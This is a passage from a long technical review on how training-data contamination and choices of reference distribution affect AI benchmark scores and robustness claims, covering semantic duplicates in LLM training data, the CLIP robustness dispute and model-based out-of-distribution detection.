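| Complementary problem (such as keeping items rather than removing them) | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
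| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

If only restatements of the same problem counted as duplicates, only the first three rows would qualify, which hold about 27 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 30 percent of the MBPP pairs. The share of test problems with a duplicate would then be lower, especially for CodeForces, but the table doesn't show by how much.

### Why decontamination misses them

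Developers try to remove test problems from their training data, a step called decontamination. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published methods and measured how many of the confirmed duplicate pairs each would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared stretch of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: shared run of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
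| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These methods compare strings, so they miss duplicates with different wording. The Olmo team had also decontaminated its data before the search, which may have removed the duplicates that are easiest to catch. The same methods might therefore catch a larger share of the duplicates in an unfiltered corpus.

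String matching can also miss exact copies when developers don't run it on the right data. The search found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that removing every exact copy of a test problem would still leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the problem and synthetic text derived from it. But a filter strict enough to remove every exercise that shares an algorithm with a test problem would also remove much of the ordinary material from which a model learns to program.

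### What training on duplicates does to a score

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores. The most direct test would be to remove them and retrain from scratch, much as researchers have done with images that resemble a test set, but this is expensive for a language model. Spiesberger and colleagues instead added duplicates. They split each benchmark in half and further trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model on versions of one half, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on both halves. The table gives its accuracy on the held-out half.

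| Further training on | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies of the other half | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates of the other half | 86.0–87.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 53.6% |
| The most similar texts that are not duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

MuSR is a set of reasoning problems told as long stories. Spiesberger and colleagues used only its 250 murder mysteries, each built from a tree of facts about two suspects. The semantic duplicates retold the same facts as a new story or changed details that did not affect the solution. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on the half of the mysteries whose duplicates the model had trained on and on the other half, so training on mysteries built in the same way helped even without a duplicate of the one being tested. Semantic duplicates did not help on ZebraLogic, but those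 results are hard to interpret because the training data already contained exact copies of its puzzles.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude from the last row that duplicates raise scores but mere similarity doesn't. MuSR is a weak test of the claim about similarity because the corpus contained nothing much like a MuSR mystery. The closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. MBPP is a fairer test, but each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gap between 48.8 and 53.6 percent could be chance.

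Gains from training on semantic duplicates are called shallow if they extend to held-out items from the same benchmark but not to a related benchmark. For MuSR and ZebraLogic, scores on the related benchmarks stayed flat. But the model was close to guessing on the detective stories used as the control for MuSR, and the control for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, which are not closely related to logic puzzles. The control for MBPP was HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, on which the model did much better than chance. Its HumanEval score rose from 55.3 to 67.0 percent after training on semantic duplicates, which suggests that some of what the model learned carried over to the only control that was both closely related and informative.

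In a further experiment with a lower dose of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries. Each mystery in the chosen half had four duplicates, the rate they had estimated for MBPP. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on held-out mysteries than those trained only on ordinary examples. For Olmo 3, there was no visible difference after five passes, and part of the later gap came from a fall in the score of the model trained without duplicates.

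Olmo 3's post-training data has no natural duplicates of MuSR, so this experiment estimates what would happen if murder mysteries were as common in training as beginners' programming exercises. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Larger developers use more data and more synthetic rephrasing, so their corpora probably contain more duplicates. Nobody has measured how this affects their models' scores.

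Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers may want to include every common task in the training data. A score inflated by duplicates can still be a good guide to performance on familiar tasks, but it misleads people who take it as evidence about unfamiliar ones.

### A corpus that researchers know completely

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. They trained models from scratch on data they had generated, which avoided the problem of searching a huge corpus.

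Each problem applies two operations in a row to a short string of letters. One operation, "rotate", replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, "move", moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model got every problem right when the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data, but far fewer right when the pairs were new.

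| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–move, move–rotate | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–move | Move–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the second case, the model carried out the operations in the familiar order. Its intermediate step was wrong, but the answer was right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the researcher Melanie Mitchell similarly says that writing out steps makes large reasoning models more accurate, but that the text may not reflect how they reached the answer.

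A very small amount of extra training fixed the failures. The model quickly learned an unseen pair when examples of it made up about 0.015 percent of the extra training data.

As with the dog in a raincoat, knowing the whole training set was not enough to decide how to describe the test item. The training set included the individual operations in move–move but not the pair, and only the model's errors show that the pair mattered.

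The same choice affects the theory. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions assign to the same set of cases. The loss can't exceed B, so the bound is uninformative once Δ reaches one half. Δ is 1 whenever no test case could occur in training, whether the test uses a new pair of familiar operations or an operation absent from the training data. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure changes in task, length and format separately, in effect describing the input in three ways.

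### Whether the failure carries over to larger models

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects to drawing broad conclusions from this experiment. He argues that rotating letters is computation rather than reasoning, because it never requires choosing between approaches or backtracking, whereas real reasoning models often change direction. He adds that the model in the study's first version had only about 600,000 parameters, and that people also reason badly outside their own field.

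A later version of the study partly answers the objection about size, but not the one about the kind of task. Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and found the same pattern. They also fine-tuned two existing models on the task. LLaMA3-8B solved 8.5 percent of problems with new pairs, and Qwen3-14B solved 0.01 percent. For these two models, "new" means only that the pairs were not in the fine-tuning data, because nobody outside the companies knows what was in the original training data.

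The training method also matters. These models learned by imitating worked examples, whereas current reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used similar problems with 24 string operations. The researchers trained a model on worked chains of three operations, then tested it on unseen chains of four.

| Training | Accuracy on unseen chains of four |
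|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on single operations | 14.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on chains of three | 42.6% |

Other experiments give mixed results. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model from near zero to between 60 and 70 percent on programming tasks that combine skills in new ways, but the model stayed near zero on tasks that needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) found that strong gains on separate mathematical skills mostly did not carry over to problems that combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. There, reinforcement learning extended the model's ability from chains of two sub-problems to chains of three to five, but only if the earlier worked examples had included some chains. Without such examples, reinforcement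 learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each sub-problem separately.

A new combination of familiar steps can therefore be a serious or a moderate obstacle, depending on how the model was trained. These experiments don't establish where the largest current models fail, but they show that a model's failure on new combinations after imitation training is poor evidence that it will still fail after reinforcement learning.

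### When the corpus is secret

Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) describes one substitute, a test that tries to infer from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Models tend to assign higher probability to texts they were trained on, and such tests usually rely on this difference.

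Membership inference gives only a weak signal at scale. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied one of the strongest methods to models of up to 1 billion parameters, and its AUROC stayed below 70 percent in practical settings. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) attributes the difficulty partly to overlap between the texts inside and outside the training corpus. For example, developers may leave out a news report but keep a dozen similar ones.

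Even a perfect membership test would show only whether a particular text was in the training data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) tests for membership using only a model's output, by measuring how much wording the output shares with the document. This method could help show that a model trained on the text of MBPP's problem 125, but it was not designed to detect whether the model trained on the exercise about the largest sum.

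A problem written after a model's training has ended and kept private almost certainly has wording that is new to the model, but the task may still be old. Most new programming exercises, for example, call for well-known algorithms. To argue that a task is new, the writer has to show that nobody is likely to have published an equivalent, which is easier for an invented operation than for a school mathematics question.

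Outsiders can also compare scores on related benchmarks, as Spiesberger and colleagues recommend. If a new model improves sharply on one set of Python exercises but not on another of similar difficulty, contamination is a plausible explanation. If it improves on both, it may be better at programming, or its training data may contain copies of both sets.

Developers could answer much of the question without releasing their data. They could search for semantic duplicates, then publish the number they found, the rule they used and the score on the problems without a known match. Current disclosures provide much less. Among the nine model releases that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, every method described in any detail compares strings. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a semantic check, and it doesn't explain how the check works.

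## How the choice of test set reverses findings about robustness

Researchers have searched for close matches among images, much as they searched for semantic duplicates in text, and also retrained a model, CLIP, without those matches. They did this as part of a dispute, from 2021 to 2025, about whether CLIP handles unfamiliar images well or had simply trained on similar ones. Their answers depended on which test set they treated as familiar and on how they described the images. CLIP is an old model now, but researchers measured these effects unusually well during the dispute.

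### What CLIP does and why researchers praised it

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web. One network computes an embedding (a list of numbers) for an image, and another computes one for a text. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's embedding is similar to that of its own caption and unlike those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short text for each possible label, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the label whose text has the embedding most similar to the photograph's.

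Researchers compared CLIP with classifiers trained on ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.28 million labelled images in a thousand classes. They tested the models on several sets of images that show the same classes in other ways.

| Test set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New images collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black and white sketches |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions of 200 of the classes |
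| ObjectNet | Objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report that most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose only about 6. People do equally well on both test sets. Across a wider range of tests, OpenAI found that CLIP closed up to 75 percent of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted data.

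OpenAI's team was more cautious than many later readers. CLIP got only 88 percent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which very simple classifiers do better, and the team called it naive to assume that with a large and varied enough training set "all data will be effectively in-distribution". *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was more robust than ImageNet classifiers on natural variations like those in the table, but generally not on the benchmark's other tests.

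### Effective robustness

A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the shifted test sets too, so a high score on sketches may only reflect a good classifier. In 2020, Taori and colleagues proposed a measure that allows for this. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its accuracy on a baseline test set predicts:

ρ(f) = accuracy of f on shifted data − β(accuracy of f on the baseline)

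The function β comes from a group of comparison models. Researchers plot each model's two accuracies and fit

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), expit is its inverse, and w and b are fitted constants. They use this form because the accuracies of many models fall close to a straight line on the logit scale. For example, suppose that comparison models with 75 percent on ImageNet typically get 63 percent on ImageNet-V2. A CLIP model that gets 75 and 69 percent then has an effective robustness of 6 points.

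Fang and colleagues used effective robustness to look for the cause of CLIP's advantage. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one model on the images with their text and another on the same images with class labels. The text made no difference to effective robustness. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which ruled out the number of images as the cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse training images.

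All of these results used ImageNet as the baseline, including for models that had not trained on it.

### Two baselines, two opposite results

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a different baseline. It tested 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images from Flickr, on ImageNet-V2. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ImageNet was the baseline, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the baseline was a test set drawn from YFCC.

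Invented figures for two models show how this happens.

| Model trained on | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on web images | Accuracy on new test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65% | 40% | 50% |
| Web images | 45% | 60% | 50% |

The two models score equally well on the new test set. Compared with their scores on ImageNet, the web-trained model gains 5 points and the other loses 15. Compared with their scores on the web images, the web-trained model loses 10 points and the other gains 10. A model tends to look robust when the baseline differs from its training data, because its low baseline score leads us to expect a low score on the new test set.

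Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict accuracy from both baselines at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

They fitted this to models trained on either dataset or on mixtures of the two. They did the same for ImageNet and LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The table gives average effective robustness in percentage points. CIFAR-10.2 is a newer test set that resembles CIFAR-10, and the other rows are averages over the four test sets described earlier.

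| Comparison | Models | One baseline | Two baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 (single baseline: CIFAR-10) | ImageNet | 3.91 | 0.56 |
| | CIFAR-10 | −1.65 | −0.76 |
| Four test sets (single baseline: ImageNet) | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| Four test sets (single baseline: ImageNet) | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |

ImageNet models look more robust than CIFAR-10 models but less robust than web-trained ones. Each comparison used a single baseline dataset, and the models that had not trained on it looked more robust.

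Some of the shrinkage is automatic, because the fitting procedure pushes the average over all the models towards zero. The gap between the two kinds of model is therefore more informative than either figure alone. That gap fell from 5.6 points to 1.3 for CIFAR-10.2, from 4.2 to 0.7 for YFCC, and from 11.0 to almost nothing for LAION. Adding a second baseline also improves any fit a little, but for LAION models on ImageNet-Sketch, the share of variation that the formula explained rose from 28 to 94 percent, far more than an irrelevant extra term could add with 107 models.

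Shi and colleagues also applied the formula to models that were not used to fit it. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. Models made by averaging a CLIP model's weights from before and after further training on ImageNet kept an average of 4.7 points. The second baseline therefore explains most of CLIP's apparent advantage, but perhaps not all the differences between training methods.

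### Removing the images closest to the test set

Diverse training data had been found to make CLIP robust, but it was unclear what in the data was responsible. One possibility was that LAION contained images very close to the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1 percent of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04 percent in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images. It classified about 35 percent of sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing close to them, and up to 69 percent when it contained a duplicate.

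To test whether the close matches caused the high scores, the team removed them and retrained the model. They measured how close two images were by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. The remaining LAION images were no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet's closest match.

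Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed close matches to ImageNet-Sketch from CLIP's training data, which took out 8.3 million of about 201 million images. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2 to 44.8 percent, while accuracy on ImageNet itself hardly changed. An ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to get only about 14 percent on the sketches. When they removed close matches to six test sets, 12.4 million images, accuracy on the sketches was still 44.1 percent. They concluded that close matches were a factor but not the main one, and that the scale and diversity of the training data had enabled CLIP to learn features that generalise better.

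They did not claim to have measured performance on an unseen style, since sketches of other animals and objects were still in the training data. To remove all sketches, they would have had to define a sketch, and they could not see what to include. They asked, for instance, whether tattoos or small drawings on objects in photographs should count.

### Removing a whole style

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), written a year later by a team with several of the same members, drew that line by texture. Images with fine-grained texture counted as natural, and images with flat or simplified texture, such as most sketches, paintings and graphics, counted as renditions. Mixed cases, such as collages, counted as ambiguous. The team labelled 19,000 LAION images by this rule and trained classifiers to sort the rest, making them strict enough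 that about 98 percent of the images they accepted into a category belonged there.

In a deduplicated LAION, at least 7.9 percent of the images, about 16 million, were renditions, and about 57 million were strictly natural. The team trained one CLIP model on the strictly natural images and others on datasets of the same size, then tested them all on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

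| 57 million training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The model trained only on natural images was slightly better on natural images than the model trained on the random sample, but less than half as accurate on renditions. The drop seems to be mainly due to the lack of renditions in its training set. That set also lacked the ambiguous images, but so did the mixture in the last row, which did best on renditions. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, and the team expects it to hold for larger training sets.

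### How both results can be true

The 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 paper. The earlier team had removed close matches to all six test sets from its data. When the later team ran its sorting programs on what remained, it found that renditions still made up at least 6.4 percent of the data, or more than 11 million images.

The measurements don't conflict, because the two experiments compared test images with the training data in different ways. For a test sketch of a dog, for example, the 2023 experiment measured how closely any single training image resembled it, while the 2024 experiment checked whether the training data contained images in that style.

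| Training data | Test sketch, described by its closest match | Test sketch, described by its style | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | In distribution | In distribution | – |
| LAION without close matches (2023) | Out of distribution | In distribution | 11% |
| Natural images only (2024) | Out of distribution | Out of distribution | 55% |

In the second column, a test image is "out of distribution" if no training image is closer to it than its nearest image in ImageNet. The two losses come from different test sets and training sets of different sizes, so their ratio is only a rough comparison. But the difference is large, which suggests that style is the more relevant of the two descriptions for CLIP.

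The later experiment does undermine the explanation offered in 2023. CLIP kept most of its accuracy on sketches when trained without the close matches, and the earlier team credited this to features learned from diverse data. Much of the diversity that helped was probably other sketches, paintings and graphics. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP trained on one style generalises to others about as poorly as ImageNet models do.

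"Style" can be broad or narrow. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on photographs plus different selections of other images. They tested every model on sketches of the same group of classes.

| Training images in addition to photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
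| Other styles, such as clip art and paintings | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of some other possible answers | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of things that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

The test sketches are in distribution for every model but the first if they are described as renditions, for the last three if they are described as sketches, and for only the last if they are described as sketches of particular classes. Training on sketches of some of the other possible answers slightly lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model learned that any sketch must show one of the classes it had already seen sketched. A description can therefore be relevant to a model's errors even when training on images that fit it doesn't reduce them.

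These results also help explain the 2023 experiment. The pruned data still contained many styles of rendition and sketches of many other things, and both can help a model recognise a sketch with no close match in its training data.

### Tests for pretrained models in 2025

By 2025, domain generalisation had the same problem. This field trains models on several kinds of image and tests them on a kind held out of training. Most recent methods start from CLIP, whose web training data may already include the held-out kind.

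Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, looked for a property of test images that would predict accuracy across five standard datasets. Similarity to the closest LAION image predicted accuracy only weakly. Alignment predicted it much better. Alignment is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of an image and its embedding of the image's correct label, measured before any further training.

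They split the test images at an alignment of 0.21, calling those above it "in-pretraining" and those below it "out-of-pretraining". The best single method, CLIPood, classified 84.7 percent of the first group correctly but only 57.1 percent of the second. They take this as evidence that current methods mostly exploit what the model learned in pretraining.

Alignment measures how well CLIP already connects an image with the right answer, so it is not surprising that it predicts accuracy. The names of the two groups are misleading, because alignment does not show whether anything like the image was in the training data. Some of the poorly aligned images are also harder. Even a model trained on examples of the held-out kind was less accurate on the poorly aligned group, falling from 91.0 to 75.8 percent, more than half the size of CLIPood's drop. In most of the datasets, alignment was lower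 when the object was small in the image. Teterwak and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.21 is somewhat subjective, and they released the scores so that others can choose their own.

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept ImageNet as the reference in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*. They trained CLIP further on ImageNet and scored 33 other datasets by how far they were from it, combining how unusual the images looked with how unfamiliar the class names were. The combined score had a correlation of −0.76 with accuracy, but the image part alone had a correlation of only −0.10. Even with the same reference, two datasets can therefore change places in the ranking depending on whether we compare their images or their class names.

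The same team tried to make CLIP forget a collection of drawings, paintings and other images instead of retraining it from scratch. Accuracy on that collection's sketches fell to 45.5 percent, compared with 57.2 percent for a model given the same extra training without the forgetting step. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 52.0 to 48.8 percent, so the procedure removed more than the intended styles.

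*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) defines "out of distribution" relative to web data instead of ImageNet. An older test set, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise and similar damage to ImageNet photographs. This damage was new to models trained on ImageNet, but the web is full of blurry and noisy pictures. The team therefore designed six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph out of small unrelated pictures, that it expected to be rare even in the web dataset LAION. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION was about 70 from LAION-C and about 40 from ImageNet-C.

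Li and colleagues also cite the models' lower accuracy as evidence that the new distortions are further out of distribution. This is weaker evidence, because they had tuned the hardest versions of the distortions until either people or a particular model could only guess. The best models still matched or beat the best of 19 people tested in a laboratory. Models therefore do not inevitably fail on inputs that are rare in their training data, at least after the further training on ImageNet that many of these models received.

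### Whether two baselines are enough

Shi and colleagues' method still requires someone to choose the two baselines. Their rule is to use one for each training dataset in the comparison, so that neither group of models benefits from a baseline that only the other group trained on. But nobody can apply the rule to a model whose training data is secret. It also assumes that the two baselines are much closer to each other than to the shifted test set. This may be reasonable for ImageNet and Flickr photographs but would be hard to defend for photographs and medical scans.

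If we added more baselines, we would still have to choose which ones, and the measure could become useless. LAION contains sketches, so we might argue for a third baseline made of sketches. Accuracy on that baseline would predict accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch almost perfectly, so every model's effective robustness would be close to zero, however well or badly it recognised sketches. The LAION baseline probably already has this effect to a small degree, because it comes from a collection that includes millions of renditions.

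CLIP can therefore have an effective robustness of zero and still be better than an ImageNet classifier at recognising sketches. Even without the close matches, it got about 45 percent of them right, against an expected 14 percent for the classifier. That whole difference should matter to a museum that wants to sort its drawings, including the part that came from seeing drawings in training. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method helps with styles a model has never seen needs training data without those styles, as in the 2024 experiment. The objection is right that no baseline is neutral, but each of these purposes gives a good reason to prefer one comparison over the others.

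## Defining the boundary by the model instead of the data

Outsiders can't search most current models' training data the way researchers searched LAION, and even with access they would disagree about the right reference population. Some researchers therefore look at the model instead. They might count an input as out of distribution if the model gets it wrong, has low confidence in its output, or represents the input badly in its internal features. Others study which features of the input the model's learned rule depends on.

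### Inputs the model gets wrong

Lin and colleagues built OODBench to test models that answer questions about images. They could not see most of these models' training data, so they defined the boundary by what such models tend to learn poorly. An object counts as out of distribution if it has little to do with the main scene or appears in an unusual form. For example, a spoon at the edge of a street scene might meet the first condition, and a crushed bicycle might meet the second.

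To find these objects, they scored images against short texts with models similar to CLIP. They argue that with ideal training this score tracks the pointwise mutual information of an image x and a description c, apart from a term that depends only on the image:

PMI(x, c) = log [ p(x, c) / ( p(x) · p(c) ) ]

This measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. An object becomes a candidate if its name scores unusually low or ranks unusually low among the possible names. Objects that all the scoring models flag go into a "hard" set, and those that only some flag go into a "simple" set. People then check the candidates against the definition. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, and ten tested models did markedly worse on them than on ordinary items, even though the objects belong to common categories.

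Lin and colleagues relate their work to research on failure detection, which labels an input in distribution if the model classifies it correctly and out of distribution if it doesn't. Under this definition, the claim that models fail out of distribution is true by definition, since every model would have an accuracy of 100 percent in distribution and zero outside it. The definition also can't be used to predict failures, because someone has to know the right answer before labeling the input. A request for next week's lottery numbers would be out of distribution whenever the model guessed wrong, even if thousands of people typed it every day.

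OODBench avoids part of this circularity because it selects items with some models and tests others. If two models each get 20 percent of images wrong and their errors are unrelated, the second will still get 80 percent right on the images that the first gets wrong. If its accuracy on those images is much lower, the two models find some of the same images difficult, which the selection method does not guarantee.

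But shared difficulty has many possible causes. A model could struggle with a tiny or half-hidden object however many such pictures it had trained on. The drop in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the items are out of distribution in any further sense, although Lin and colleagues use it that way. They also report that the items overlap very little in meaning with the training data of models whose data is public. This is better evidence, but it relies on the comparison with training data that the method was meant to replace.

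### Inputs the model represents badly

A model's internal activity can be measured before anyone knows the right answer, so a definition based on it need not be circular. Suresh and colleagues measure this activity with a sparse autoencoder. When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild x from a much longer list, z, most of whose entries are zero:

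z = ReLU(Wx + b), rebuilt x = Dz

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, b and D are learned. Each entry of z is a feature, and many features correspond to recognisable concepts. Training minimises ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises total activation, which keeps most features at zero.

If the autoencoder has learned the model's usual internal states, an unusual input should produce a state that it rebuilds poorly, that needs many features, or both. Suresh and colleagues combine the two signs into an energy score:

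F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ · log( (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ )

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data, and pᵢ is the share of that data on which feature i is active. A feature active on one example in a thousand has a weight of about 6.9, and one active on half the examples has a weight of zero.

The clearest test of this idea uses TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 and essentially free of typos. The researchers trained a 25-million-parameter language model only on these stories. Each token was a single character, so a typo could not change how a word was split into tokens. They then put one typo in a varying share of the words, without changing any word's length. The number of active features rose almost in proportion to that share, and with a typo in every word it was nearly 30 percent higher than on clean text. The measure therefore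 responds to at least one change that was new to the model.

The team then added typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, and gave them to three larger models.

| Model | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy with typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

Llama also had more active features when the questions contained typos. But the web is full of typos, so they can't be new to Llama in the way they were new to the story model. If we call typos out of distribution because Llama handles them badly, the definition is circular again. Perhaps typos in exam questions are rare in Llama's training data, but showing that would require searching the data.

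The energy score also depends on a reference population. The story model's autoencoder learned from the same stories as the model, but Llama's autoencoder learned from a million chatbot conversations, so s and pᵢ describe how Llama processes those conversations. A kind of document that is rare in chats could get a high score for that reason alone, even if it is common in Llama's pretraining data.

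The score can be useful even if we don't settle whether the inputs it picks out are really out of distribution. When the researchers trained the story model further on text with typos, samples with energy above the 70th percentile lowered its loss over 3 percent more than the lowest-energy tenth did. With the high-energy samples, the model also reached a comparable loss in two thirds of the steps.

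### Whether uncertainty and features answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's uncertainty and features can't reliably show whether an input came from a different distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has the features it uses to tell dogs from cats, since it had no reason to learn what distinguishes animals from aircraft. The aeroplane can look normal on both measures, because uncertainty reflects how hard it is to choose between the known labels, and distance in feature space reflects how unusual the model's internal representation is.

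For a classifier trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, using distance in feature space to detect dogs as out of distribution gave an AUROC of 53.7 percent. This was barely better than guessing, because the classifier represented dogs much like cats.

A simple linear classifier trained on features from both familiar and outside images can be used to estimate how well any feature-based detector could do, since a real detector would not have the outside images to train on. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups on difficult datasets. With features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale image data, it still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. This limit is only approximate, because a more flexible classifier might do somewhat better.

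A detector's performance also depends on which features it uses. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of a standard method by more than 10 points on average. But the best features for detecting one collection of outside images made the method worse at detecting others. This fits the earlier result that no test can detect every kind of anomaly.

Using a model's uncertainty to draw the boundary produces errors in both directions. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is unsure which label to choose even though the photographs come from its own dataset. Uncertainty separated these from outside images with an AUROC of only about 60 percent. In the other direction, detectors set to accept 95 percent of familiar images also accepted more than 60 percent of outside images, averaged over 14 models and several methods. With BART, a language model trained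 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, uncertainty-based detection missed over 90 percent of examples from two other datasets.

Two common remedies do not solve the problem. One is to measure only the uncertainty that comes from limited training data, but that uncertainty disappears as the data grows, even though out-of-distribution inputs still exist. The other is to add an "anything else" category. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It put bottles and cans in the extra category, but often not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

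These experiments assume that an image's source determines whether it is out of distribution, but that assumption is disputed for general-purpose models. A developer who only wants to predict mistakes may be glad when a detector flags a confusing ImageNet photograph, and may not mind if it accepts images from outside ImageNet that the model handles well. The aeroplane is still a problem for this developer, because the model gets it wrong and neither the model's uncertainty nor its features signal the mistake.

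The energy score is less likely to fail because the model doesn't represent a relevant feature. Representing spelling helps a language model predict every character, whereas representing wings doesn't help a classifier tell cats from dogs. But the energy score gives more weight to rarely active features, and a rare feature may be irrelevant to whether the answer is right.

### Which features the learned rule uses

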